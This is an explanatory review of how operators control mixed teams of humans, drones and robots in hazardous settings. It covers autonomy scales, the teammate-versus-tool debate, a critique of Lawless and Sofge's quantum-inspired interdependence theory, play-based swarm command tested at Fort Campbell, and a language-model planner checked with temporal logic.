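# Controlling mixed teams of humans and autonomous machines: indirect control, self-governance and user trust in hostile environments

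## Mixed teams and the limits of direct control

A mixed team is any combination of humans, robots and software agents working on a shared task. Researchers also call it a human-autonomy team, a human-AI team or a hybrid team. These labels overlap, and *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten related terms. Fire services, armed forces and energy companies want such teams because machines can go where people would get hurt, but controlling the teams is hard.

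In a hypothetical example, an explosion has damaged an industrial site. One operator, the person who directs the machines, sits in a van at the gate. Two firefighters, twelve drones and four ground robots are inside the fence looking for survivors and leaks, and the radio link to the van drops for minutes at a time. This is a hostile environment, meaning a setting that endangers team members or disrupts their links and sensing. The cause can be physical hazards, as here, or an adversary who might, for example, jam the radio.

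Direct control means commanding the movements or individual actions of a particular member, such as flying one drone through a window with a joystick. Indirect control means changing what a team does through goals, limits, incentives, surroundings or a few influential members. An operator uses it when telling the drones to search the north tower first and keep away from the storage tanks. When the link is down, the team has to fall back on self-governance, applying rules to itself about authority, permitted actions, conflicts and handovers without waiting for an outside order. For example, a rule might say that after a minute of radio silence the nearest drone climbs to relay the signal.

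All of this requires machines with some autonomy, the ability to choose how to pursue a goal without step-by-step instruction. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish it from automation, which does a narrow job that someone programmed in advance. A drone that holds its altitude in gusty wind is automated. A drone that finds a corridor full of rubble and works out another way in has some autonomy. Lyons and colleagues admit that the distinction is partly subjective, since both drones run on algorithms. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) goes further and treats autonomy as a relationship in which people grant it to a machine, either because testing has shown that the machine can cope or because the environment makes control impossible. If the radio link fails, for example, the operator has to grant the drones autonomy even if testing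 hasn't shown that they can cope.

Hardly any experiments on "human-AI teams" resemble this site, with its three people and sixteen machines. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found that 34 paired one human with one AI and none combined several humans with several AIs. The review only included papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", so it will have missed work on robot groups that goes by other names.

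### Four limits on direct control

The first limit on direct control is the operator's attention. Suppose the operator needs ten seconds to look at one machine's video, work out what it is doing and decide whether to step in. A full round of sixteen machines takes 160 seconds, so each machine goes unwatched for two and a half minutes at a time, and the operator has no time to talk to the firefighters. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), who study the supervision of remote robots on offshore energy platforms, count operator overload among the main risks. Automating more of the work helps less than one would hope because monitoring automation often adds complexity, as Lyons and colleagues point out. Early vigilance experiments found that even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one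 person can supervise at a required level of performance.

Communication delays and outages limit direct control as well. A drone flying at five metres a second over a connection with a two-second delay is already ten metres beyond where the operator sees it. In a three-minute outage it can travel 900 metres. The operator also loses track of what the machines are doing. Hastie and colleagues describe underwater robots that have only intermittent contact with the surface, so their supervisors can think of several explanations for the same behaviour. A vehicle that spirals upwards might look broken when it is only surfacing for a GPS fix.

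Some events are over before a person can react, even with a working link to the machine. If a ceiling gives way, the drone underneath has to dodge on its own. Letting the machine run by itself and hand control back when things go wrong often fails, as *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* explains, because the person needs time to grasp the situation, prepare and act. They are probably looking somewhere else, since autonomy was meant to free them for other work. A machine that can't handle a situation may do better to raise the alarm and switch to something it can do safely, like backing out the way it came.

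Finally, nobody in the van can command everyone on the site. A dazed worker who wanders out of a building doesn't take orders from the operator, and the firefighters may answer to their own commander. ARLIS (2021), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes disaster response as a system of several human-AI teams, one of which might only judge whether a second disaster is coming, such as a tsunami after an earthquake. An operator may only be able to inform such a team or ask it for help. Some machines might not obey every order either. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that break rules of engagement. Better radios and displays could ease the other limits, but they won't give the operator authority over other crews.

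### Levels of autonomy

Researchers usually describe the range between joystick control and full delegation as a scale. The best known, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. As *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises it, at level 1 the human makes and carries out every decision, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to. Robotics has its own versions. The scale in *MOSAIC* (2026), a control framework for teams of different robots on scientific missions, runs from full remote driving to autonomy over the whole mission. A robot can move up or down this scale at any time, which is called variable autonomy. On the damaged site, a drone might be under joystick control while it inches past a casualty, then have to move up several levels when the radio cuts out.

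Losing the radio link causes a further problem for these scales. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) defines one level as full autonomy that the human can override. A drone might fit that description while the link is up, but nobody can override it when the link is down, so the same drone with the same software then belongs somewhere else on the scale.

A single autonomy level is too coarse to describe even one robot. Parasuraman and colleagues split the old scale across four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) applies this split to a robot that develops a fault. The robot leads in detecting the fault (levels 7 to 10), the human usually leads in choosing the response (levels 1 to 4), and the two share the execution (levels 5 and 6). If those levels were 8, 3 and 5, their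 average would be a little over 5, and an operator could not tell from it who should choose the response.

A single autonomy level describes a whole team even less well than it describes one machine. Eight drones might map the roof almost unsupervised while another waits for permission before it enters a room with a firefighter inside, and a ground robot might drive itself to a valve but leave the operator to turn it. Saying that this team is "at level 6" would be close to meaningless. A useful description has to specify who decides what, for each member and task, and what changes when the communication link drops.

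The single scale also assumes that more automation means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects this. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, describes his alternative, which puts automation and human control on separate axes so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. A digital camera is a standard example. The correction is reasonable, but the camera example doesn't cover machines that can lose contact with their operators.

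### Teammates or tools

Shneiderman is also the most prominent opponent of calling machines "teammates". The essay collection *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) revisits this years-long debate.

Lyons and colleagues use the example of a pilot to argue that the word "team" can apply to people and machines. The pilot readily hands the plane to an autopilot but would recoil if a drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the autopilot's job is rigid, predictable and easy to check, while flying with the drone means giving up control and trusting it to help when needed. When a machine is highly autonomous and its work is closely tied to a person's, Lyons and colleagues expect people to draw on the social habits they use with each other, and they think designers should make use of this. The National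 Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists interdependent roles, common understanding, mutual trust and some operational independence among the features of a team. Apart from trust, none of these obviously requires a human mind, and supporters of the term often point to search dogs as an example.

There is some evidence that the framing changes behaviour. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants either collaborated with a partner as a teammate or directed it like a tool. Those in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to an autonomous agent as to a human. But they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only when the partner was human.

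The main objection is that machines have no stake in the outcome. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* frames this as a lack of vulnerability, since a machine has nothing to gain or lose and people bear the harm when it fails. If a drone burns, the fire service loses equipment, and if it gives bad directions, a firefighter who follows them may die. Participants in *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (2026) ran into the same problem when they tried to apply measures of human team quality to AI members. They couldn't make sense of items about effort and rewards, and one remarked that non-humans have no intrinsic motivation for the team to succeed.

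The objection is also about responsibility. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Botvinick and Gershman (2025) argue that humans are currently the only agents who can be accountable. They were writing about laboratories, but the point also applies to mixed teams. According to the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), Shneiderman worries that calling machines teammates blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

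That worry may be partly misplaced, because people don't seem to excuse a human for having an AI partner. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged morally serious mistakes where it was unclear how two partners shared responsibility. They assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. An operator who has lost the link to a machine might therefore be blamed even though they could not have intervened.

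Defenders of "teammate" reply that the word does not imply equality. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) holds that team members can have very different authority and responsibility, and that humans should stay in charge. McCarthy, who leans towards the teammate side, reports the complaint that opponents confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". This seems right, but it leaves the word meaning much less. Without shared stakes or equal authority and responsibility, a teammate is a machine that depends on others, adapts to them and communicates well. Shneiderman could probably accept such a machine if it were called something else.

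The two camps give different design advice. McCarthy quotes a formula for the human's role from the tool camp: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". In *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology), Shneiderman asks for information-rich displays and more human control as automation increases. On the damaged site, the operator would preview all twelve search paths on a map, approve them and be able to stop any of them. The teammate camp wants machines that announce what they intend to do, keep track of what others know and pass on information before anyone asks. A drone designed this way would warn a firefighter that the stairs have collapsed and say that it is going to check the other staircase. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) borrows from both camps. It uses the word "teammate" but calls for a named human owner for every AI system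 ("not a committee"), and for a decision on each task about whether a person approves the machine's choices or only supervises and can intervene.

The operator in the van needs both kinds of design. Preview-and-approve works well while the radio is working. When the radio cuts out, the operator can't approve anything, and the firefighters have only the information the drones send them directly.

It is much less clear whether teammate-like machines make better teams. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) conclude that closely intertwined mixed teams usually do worse than all-human or all-AI ones. In one simulated emergency response task, the mixed teams came last and the AI-only teams came first. These findings call for caution because, as Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge, many of the "teammates" in these experiments are really tools, and because the review dates from mid-2024,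 so its agents are far weaker than current ones. Calling an AI a teammate probably won't be enough to make a team work better either. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found that employees who saw their AI as a teammate accepted it more readily, but that presenting an AI as a teammate could lower some kinds of acceptance once the analysis accounted for how much of a mind people saw in it.

McCarthy also describes a third camp, which drops both words and studies "joint activity". Its members measure the whole team's performance and ask which arrangement of people and machines improves it. This approach looks like the most practical of the three for an operator with sixteen machines and a bad radio, because nobody has to decide what a drone is first.

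### Why control leads to trust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on another team member under uncertainty and risk. An operator who can correct every action needs little trust, because they can catch any mistake in time. Each of the four limits reduces the operator's ability to correct actions, so the operator must depend more on the team. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that control is the main way people protect themselves against a partner's behaviour, and that the more control they keep, the less room they leave for autonomy or trust.

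Hastie and colleagues had 25 people deal with a simulated oil rig emergency through a robot assistant, once choosing which robots to send and once just agreeing to the assistant's proposals. Overall, the amount of control made no significant difference to trust. A difference appeared only when the researchers split the participants by which version came first. Those who began with less control expected the assistant to make errors 10% of the time, against 20% for the others (both medians). This is weak evidence, because it comes from one questionnaire item in a small sample of non-experts, but it suggests that people who hand over control early won't necessarily trust the machines less as a result.

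## The interdependence theory of team control

The limits on direct control described so far are practical, and a faster link or a second operator would ease most of them. William Lawless, of Paine College in Georgia, and Donald Sofge, a roboticist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, think a deeper limit would remain even with a perfect radio. They hold that the more the members of a team depend on one another, the more autonomous the team becomes, and the more indirect any outside control has to be.

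*A Physics of Interdependence for Human-robot-machine Organizations* (Lawless, 2009) called the project "high-risk research". Two short papers for symposia of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, then applied it to mixed teams. *Trust and Interdependence in Controlling Multi-Agent Multi-Tasking Autonomous Teams* (Lawless and Sofge, 2013) sketched the equations in two pages, and *The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust* (Lawless and Sofge, 2014) gave a fuller argument. A later version became a chapter of the 2016 book *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*. Robust intelligence means, roughly, the ability to keep making good decisions when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain. Lawless and Sofge treat it as something a group can have and think interdependence increases it.

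### The argument

The argument is spread across several papers and starts from the observation that team members adjust to one another. Lawless and Sofge give the example of an assembly line, where one worker makes a part and the next expects that part and adds to it. On the damaged site, if one drone finds a staircase blocked, a second drone might try the other staircase and a firefighter might wait.

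The next premise is that this adjustment lowers the uncertainty of the team as a whole. If everyone responds to everyone else, fewer combinations of actions are likely. The team also needs fewer instructions, and in that sense becomes more autonomous.

The third premise is that a command to a single member disturbs the adjustment. Lawless and Sofge say the least about it, although their conclusion depends on it. The assembly line example suggests why this might be true, since the second worker no longer knows what to do when the first does something unexpected. An order from the van could have the same effect if it pulls one drone away from a staircase that the others think it is searching.

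So an outsider should control the team through its goals, resources, boundaries and competition rather than through its individual members. In *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless (2019) describes a team that receives a mission, draws on limited energy and obeys rules of engagement. Lawless and Sofge write far more about competition than about the other three. They want rival groups to check each other, which they call self-governance. They accept that machine learning can steer swarms (large groups of robots that mostly follow local rules) into patterns, but they don't think it can handle a team whose members do different jobs that depend on each other.

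### What information theory supports

The second premise has a solid mathematical basis. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If something has n equally likely states, H = log n, where the logarithm is base 2. A drone that could be in any of eight rooms has an entropy of log 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

For two members A and B, the formula is

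H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A;B)

H(A) and H(B) are the uncertainties about each member alone, and H(A,B) is the uncertainty about the pair. The mutual information, I(A;B), is how much an observer learns about one member by seeing the other.

Coordination lowers joint uncertainty, as the theory requires. Suppose two drones are each equally likely to take the left or the right staircase, so each drone's choice has an entropy of one bit. If they choose independently, the four combinations are equally likely and the joint entropy is two bits. If the second drone always takes the staircase that the first one didn't, only two combinations remain and the joint entropy is one bit. If it does so nine times out of ten, the joint entropy is about 1.47 bits.

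The rest of the argument doesn't follow from the formula. An operator who tosses a coin and then orders the drones up opposite staircases also produces a joint entropy of one bit, so low joint entropy can result from complete direct control. The joint entropy is also one bit if the second drone always follows the first up the same staircase, which makes the second drone redundant. This is hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that redundant members weaken interdependence.

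The staircase example also shows when the third premise holds. If the operator orders the first drone left and the second drone notices and goes right, the order does no harm. If the operator directs the second drone without checking where the first one is, the mutual information falls to zero and the pair is back at two bits. Commands do harm when the operator knows less than the team members do and the members can't adjust afterwards. That will often be true on a site with a bad radio, but it is another practical limit and doesn't show that teamwork itself rules out direct control.

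### Where the quantum analogy begins

Lawless and Sofge go well beyond this formula. In ordinary information theory a pair can't be less uncertain than its more uncertain member, so the two drones can never get below one bit. Quantum physics allows it. Two entangled particles can be in the joint state

(|00> + |11>)/√2

where |00> means that both are in state 0 and |11> that both are in state 1. Each particle taken alone carries one bit of uncertainty, yet the entropy of the pair is zero. Lawless and Sofge use this state to represent an interdependent team and prove that nobody can split it into a separate state for each member. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025), a recent statement of the theory, sets the joint entropy of an interdependent team at zero.

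The proof is correct, but it is about particles. The argument for applying it to people is that nobody can divide a good team's performance into individual contributions, which the National Academies also concluded. But many ordinary things have that property without needing quantum physics to explain it. For example, nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

The 2013 paper also borrows an equation for opposed viewpoints:

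[A,B] = iC

The bracket is shorthand for AB − BA. A and B are now operators (in practice, matrices), one for each side's view. Lawless and Sofge say that i represents "phase space" and C is a gap in knowledge of reality, though in physics i is the square root of −1. *A Thermodynamics of Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2015) describes C as a distance between the two views. When the sides agree, AB equals BA and the bracket is zero. When they disagree, the bracket is nonzero and the theory predicts that opinion will swing back and forth between them.

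When an equation like this describes position and momentum in quantum mechanics, C is a known constant, and it follows that the two quantities cannot both be precise at once. To get the same result for a team, we would need to know which matrix stands for "the leak is in the north tower", which one stands for "the leak is in the south tower", and what units C has. The 2013 paper does not specify these, so for now the equation only records that two groups disagree.

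Another problem with the latest version is that its conclusion doesn't follow from its equation. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* splits a team's energy between holding itself together, which it measures as structural entropy production (SEP), and doing its work, which at its best reaches maximum entropy production (MEP). It proposes an uncertainty relation, ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ 1, and concludes that a team with a tight structure will be highly productive. It is plausible that a team that spends less time quarrelling gets more done, but Δ stands for uncertainty, so the relation implies only that a very predictable structure goes with very unpredictable performance, such as doing brilliantly one day and terribly the next.

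### Cooperation, competition and tragic mistakes

The theory's advice about competition doesn't need the quantum mathematics. Lawless and Sofge recommend cooperation for solvable problems, where the team only has to carry out a known procedure efficiently, and competition between viewpoints for unsolved ones. Competition produces new information but also more uncertainty and disruption. A team would cooperate to close a valve by the manual, for example. If nobody knows where the gas is coming from, the operator might do better to have two groups argue for different sources in front of someone who is undecided.

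In the theory, these undecided onlookers, or "neutrals", weigh the arguments and settle the question, as swing voters or a jury do, because committed people rarely change sides. Lawless and Sofge call the standoff between the two sides a Nash equilibrium, which is confusing because in game theory the term means a situation where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

This puts them at odds with a large body of research. Robert Axelrod found that competition left everyone worse off in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both lose if both betray. A review of human teamwork that Lawless and Sofge cite also favours cooperation. They reply that laboratory groups usually have three to six members, too few to generate real competition, and that cooperation between rivals such as Apple and Google would be collusion. They also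 cite the psychologist Richard Hackman, who found in field studies that conflict made teams more creative. The two sides may be addressing different questions, since Lawless and Sofge want competition between teams and cooperation within them.

Debate also takes time, which a drone under a falling ceiling does not have. Lawless accepts this, and wants a team to follow a single leader once it has a mission and to debate when the mission changes or uncertainty arises, "if time permits".

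In the theory, competition also protects against tragic mistakes. Lawless and Sofge argue that a very tightly bound group gets better at well-defined tasks but stops taking in information from outside. Their examples include the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the US Department of Energy, which contaminated large areas with radioactive waste while it regulated itself.

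When team members copy each other's beliefs, they also copy each other's errors, so averaging their estimates no longer makes the result more accurate. If nine drones estimate a casualty's position with independent errors of about nine metres each, the average of their estimates will be off by about three metres. But if all nine rely on the same map, and the map is off by nine metres, the average will be off by nine metres too.

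But the warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. The 2014 paper places cults, gangs and "well-run teams" at the high end of interdependence, while the later papers describe the best teams as the most interdependent. The theory gives no figure for how much interdependence is too much, which an operator would want to know.

### Evidence from firms, armies and waste sites

Most of the evidence comes from human organisations. Lawless reasoned that spare workers interfere with the links between the others, so overstaffed teams should do worse. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* counts this as the theory's first successful prediction. Lawless reports that the test, a comparison of the world's top oil firms, found less redundancy in firms from freer countries. In 2017, Exxon produced about as much oil as China's Sinopec with roughly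 an eighth of the employees. A second study found that freer countries had smaller armed forces, and that redundancy was associated with corruption.

These comparisons are weak. The oil study treats extra staff for the same output as a sign of redundancy, but that is also what poor productivity means, so the two were bound to go together. The differences could also have more ordinary causes. A state-controlled company might keep workers on for political reasons, and one firm might hire contractors for work that another does itself. Free countries also tend to be rich enough to buy equipment instead of employing more soldiers. Lawless suggests that surplus jobs may be payoffs, which would explain the link with corruption without any theory of interdependence.

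The Department of Energy takes advice on cleaning up its nuclear sites from boards of local citizens. It recommended that the boards decide by consensus but didn't require it, and Lawless treats the resulting difference between boards as a natural experiment. The board at Hanford, in Washington State, sought consensus, while the one at Savannah River, in South Carolina, used majority votes. By 2019, Savannah River had closed eight tanks of high-level waste and filled 4,200 canisters with waste sealed in glass; Hanford had done neither. Outside evaluators also found personal attacks at Hanford's meetings and camaraderie at Savannah River's, even though a consensus rule is meant to reduce conflict.

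One episode at Savannah River comes close to indirect control in practice. After a 2005 law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission some oversight of tank closures, the commission and the department exchanged plans and questions for almost seven years without closing any more tanks. In November 2011 state regulators complained publicly, the citizens' board, which couldn't give orders to anyone, recommended closing two tanks immediately, and the agencies quickly agreed.

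Still, this compares two sites with different waste and different equipment. Savannah River was already filling canisters in 1996, when its board first recommended closing tanks, and a plant that does this takes years to build. In 2011 the state complained that the department was about to miss a legal deadline, which may have moved the agencies more than the vote did. A study of Japanese students in simulated workshops on siting a waste repository is closer to a proper experiment. Groups under majority rule explored more solutions and were more ready to act than groups seeking consensus. However, Lawless's colleagues ran the study, and his account of it gives no numbers.

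Lawless also models the tank dispute as an electrical circuit, in which the audience's resistance R determines whether an argument settles. With R = 0 the two sides oscillate forever, with R = 2 they compromise, and with R = 3 one side wins. He chose these values "not knowing the units", so the circuit can illustrate his account but can't be evidence for it.

The newer evidence is no stronger. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* calculates that SpaceX earned 1.6 times as much per employee as Boeing's space business, but it uses figures from different years and bases its description of how the two firms work largely on one engineer's anecdote. It reports a correlation of 0.92 between economic freedom and human development across a dozen countries, most of them chosen because they were in or near a conflict. Neither freedom nor development measures how much the members of a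 team depend on each other. The paper also notes that the average of its "advantages of interdependence" is close to Ukraine's estimated kill ratio against Russia and that their sum is close to Israel's against Hamas. Being free to choose between an average and a sum makes such matches easier to find.

### Can anyone test the theory?

A proper test would measure a team's interdependence first and its performance afterwards. Lawless and Sofge do offer a measure:

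ρ = (MS_G − MS_S) / (MS_G + (n − 1) MS_S)

MS_G is how much groups differ from one another on some factor, MS_S is how much individuals differ within their groups, and n is the number of members in a group. Statisticians call this measure the intraclass correlation. Lawless and Sofge say it runs from −1 for a collection of independent individuals to +1 for slavish obedience to the group.

That reading is wrong at the lower end. Independent individuals give a value near 0. If the two drones that always take opposite staircases are scored 0 for left and 1 for right, many such pairs give exactly −1, because every pair has the same average and all the variation is within the pairs. So the formula gives a perfectly coordinated pair the value that the paper assigns to no coordination. It also needs data from several comparable teams that have already worked together, so the operator can't learn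 much from it about a new team. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* accepts that the effect of adding a member is unknown until the team's entropy changes.

Lawless's main reply is that measuring a team destroys what is being measured, because questioning members one at a time turns the team back into individuals, much as measuring an entangled particle ends the entanglement. In a study he did for US Air Force educators, fighter pilots' exam results on air combat were not associated with who won simulated or real fights, but the amount of combat training was. Lawless concludes that belief and action are "orthogonal", so data on one can't reveal the other. A simpler reading is that flying is a skill people learn by practice.

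The reply also makes the theory very hard to refute. Lawless acknowledges that a zero correlation normally suggests two things are unrelated, but argues that interdependent people in different roles should produce zero correlations as well. If both a strong correlation and no correlation count as signs of interdependence, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. Lawless does call his model "temporary".

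Others working with information theory have reached different conclusions. Lawless and colleagues report that Roger Conant found in 1976 that interdependence hinders an organisation's performance, and that Ira Moskowitz, one of their co-authors, has since modified Conant's ideas into a measure of "team efficiency". *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (2017) doesn't use the analogy between teams and entangled particles. It requires that a team never do worse than its human or its machine would alone, and proposes a way of combining their predicted paths to achieve this. An experimenter could check that condition by testing the team, the human and the machine separately. Chen and colleagues note that Lawless himself has said there is no formal mathematical foundation for designing and operating autonomous teams. They also criticise work in this area for relying on fixed task boundaries,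 which is a problem for a theory about constant adjustment. A separate design method, interdependence analysis, identifies what each team member needs from which others and doesn't depend on the quantum model.

The 2014 paper said that controlling interdependence in mixed teams of humans and robots "cannot be done presently" and that indirect control "may be feasible". *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless and Moskowitz, 2025) still describes interdependence as too difficult to manipulate in the laboratory, even with human teams. The closest mixed-team case is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her about six seconds before impact but never alerted its human operator, who saw her one second before impact and braked one second after. Lawless blames the lack of interdependence between car and operator. The case supports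 the modest premise that teammates need to keep each other informed, although Uber's engineers had also disconnected the car's emergency brakes.

*The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* lists a few working examples of interdependence between people and machines. One is a system that takes direct control of an F-16 to rescue it when the pilot blacks out.

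## Commanding by goals and plays

Lawless and Sofge advise outsiders to control a team through its goals and boundaries. Armies have long done this. Under what soldiers call mission command, an order states what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to the people who carry it out. Historians usually trace the idea to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals couldn't see most of a battlefield or get messages across it quickly. Suppose a platoon has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross. If the bridge collapses at ten, the platoon leader knows the convoy still needs a way over the river and can look for a ford without asking anyone.

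The operator's order to search the north tower first and keep away from the storage tanks is the same kind of command. It sets a priority and a limit but doesn't specify a flight path.

Machines have generally been bad at working out actions from a purpose, so designers prepared the actions in advance. In 2000 Christopher Miller and two colleagues described an interface called Playbook, and Miller later developed the approach with Raja Parasuraman. The name comes from sport, where a coach calls a play the team has rehearsed instead of telling each player where to run. In a control system, a play is a named, prepared group behaviour that an operator can call and adjust. Miller and Parasuraman wanted operators to choose each time how much detail to give. Giving more detail makes the machines' behaviour easier to predict but takes more effort, and specifying every route saves little effort over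 manual control.

Unlike mission command, a play specifies a method without its purpose. The platoon leader knows why the bridge matters, so they can abandon the method and still pursue the purpose. The drones receive an area and an altitude, but their order doesn't include the goal of finding survivors.

### From intent to motion

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a play-based system that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, a programme on robot swarms for urban combat run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The paper calls plays "tactics". Suppose the operator in the van has this system.

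The chain starts with an intent, say to find anyone lying in the yard north of the tower. The operator picks a play by drawing its symbol on a map of the site, where a circle means "overhead scan". The operator then sets the parameters, outlining the 60-by-40-metre yard and drawing a no-go zone round the tanks. Some numbers can also be adjusted in a pop-up window. By default, the play uses five drones, leaves 10 metres between waypoints and chooses the altitude automatically.

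The software can now divide the yard into 24 squares and produce an order to go to each one. It assigns the orders after the drones bid for them. Going to a place is a primitive, a basic behaviour of one machine. To carry it out, a drone runs algorithms that estimate its position, plan a path and steer round obstacles, and these algorithms control its motors.

Reports travel back up the same chain. Each drone keeps sending its position, battery level, health and current job, and if nothing arrives for seven seconds, the display marks the drone as out of contact. The play's symbol is black while the play waits, blue while it runs, and then green if it succeeds or red if it fails. Places that a camera has just captured appear in full colour and fade to magenta over twenty minutes, so the operator can see how old the information is.

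An operator can link plays into a longer plan. By default, a play starts only if the one before it succeeded, so a ground robot might wait for the drones to finish scanning the yard before it drives in. A "not" symbol makes a play start only if the previous one failed. The operator can use this to set up a backup, such as sending the ground robot to look around if the scan fails.

The operator saves effort because one circle and one outline produced 24 orders. Commanding forty drones in a much bigger yard would still take one circle and one outline.

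### The 2021 field experiment

Northrop Grumman's team took 274 machines to Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021: 158 quadcopters, 97 wheeled robots and 19 small fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. The site was a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings, and printed markers stood in for people, bombs and other objects. One operator controlled up to 174 machines at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Missions could last three and a half hours.

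The operator started one mission with nine tactics and 14 sketched parameters, such as search areas, routes and a recovery point where drones with low batteries should land. Three fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town first. A minute later quadcopters began scanning three areas, and a minute after that wheeled robots set off along the sketched routes for two zones in the north. Three of the nine tactics seem to have been timers that kept these steps apart, so about six commands put every available machine to work. In another run, with 100 machines, the swarm reported 600 objects in roughly the first 20 minutes. This is impressive as a test of command, although spotting a printed marker is much easier than spotting a person under rubble.

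The swarm was mostly used for observation, though. Northrop Grumman mainly took part in the first of the mission's four phases, which covered deployment and reconnaissance. Later phases involved raiding buildings, which the wheeled robots couldn't enter because they couldn't sense their surroundings or estimate their own position accurately enough. The digital map also lacked the town's trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand. When hardware failed or the machines lacked the autonomy for a job, the operator sometimes had no useful play to call, and machines sat idle. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware and new tactics to solve this, which seems optimistic because they also describe navigation in cities as an ongoing research problem.

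The ratio of one operator to 174 machines leaves out the other people who helped run the experiment. A commander decided what the swarm should do next and an engineer monitored the network and the machines' health, both from the same roof as the operator. On the site, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff placed machines, recovered them and watched for danger. An engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. Including the operator, that makes 13 or 14 people, or about one for every 13 machines. The core team were all experts in the system, so the experiment can't show how well an ordinary soldier or firefighter would do, or how heavy they would find the workload.

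### Language models and temporal logic

An operator of Northrop Grumman's system has to learn a symbol for every play. The engineer who built a feature usually chose its symbol, and some symbols were hard to remember. With a language model, the operator could say what they want instead. But the model may put steps in the wrong order or include some that no robot can perform. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* by combining a language model with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

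Temporal logic adds a few symbols to ordinary logic. □ means "always", ◇ means "now or at some later point" and U means "until". Chen and colleagues designed their system for emergencies at a chemical plant, and one of their written plans covers high-voltage electrical fires. It calls for inspecting the scene and then cutting the power, or using foam as an alternative. Experts turned this into a rule, which forms one part of a longer formula:

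□(hvf → (insp ∧ ◇(cut ∧ ◇ext)))

In words, whenever there is a high-voltage fire (hvf), inspect it (insp), cut the power at some point (cut), and extinguish the fire then or later (ext).

Software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram in which arrows connect possible states of the mission. Each finished task moves a marker along an arrow. The mission is on course as long as the marker can still reach a success state; otherwise, the team can no longer satisfy the formula. The sequence "inspect, cut, extinguish" passes, but "inspect, extinguish, cut" fails because the rule requires extinguishing after the power is cut.

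The formula would allow a robot to inspect the fire, spray live equipment, cut the power and spray again. Preventing this requires a further condition, ¬ext U cut, which means no extinguishing until the power is off. The formula also omits foam. If rubble has buried the switch, the written plan lets a robot use foam without cutting the power, but a strict check against the formula would reject that. Checking a plan is only useful if experts have got the formula right.

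Once the rules have settled which tasks take priority (at the plant, rescues come first), the language model breaks each task into steps. On the damaged site, a drone might see flames at a switchboard, and image recognition would label them as an electrical fire. The model would look up the most similar plan in a library, take account of nearby equipment and the robots' skills, and propose a few sequences of steps. The operator could approve one or correct it by typing or speaking, perhaps to say that there is foam by the gate. An optimiser would then assign each step to a suitable robot.

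Chen and colleagues tested the system in a simulated plant one kilometre square, where one operator supervised 40 robots. In 11 minutes the team handled 41 tasks, which the system broke into 155 steps. In a harder comparison with other language-model planners, the system completed 96% of its tasks and finished 72.6 tasks on average. The next best results were 76% and 31.3 tasks.

Chen and colleagues describe human involvement as sparse, but the operator still made 140 inputs in those 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. When the researchers removed human checks in a separate test, the number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. In one case the system classified green smoke as a useful resource, and an expert had to relabel it as a toxic gas fire.

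Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, also tried the system. The non-specialists took 48 seconds to make a plan with it, compared with 101 seconds by hand. Chen and colleagues' abstract reports a 49% fall in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. When they measured stress by heart rate and skin conductance, they found a fall of only about 11%.

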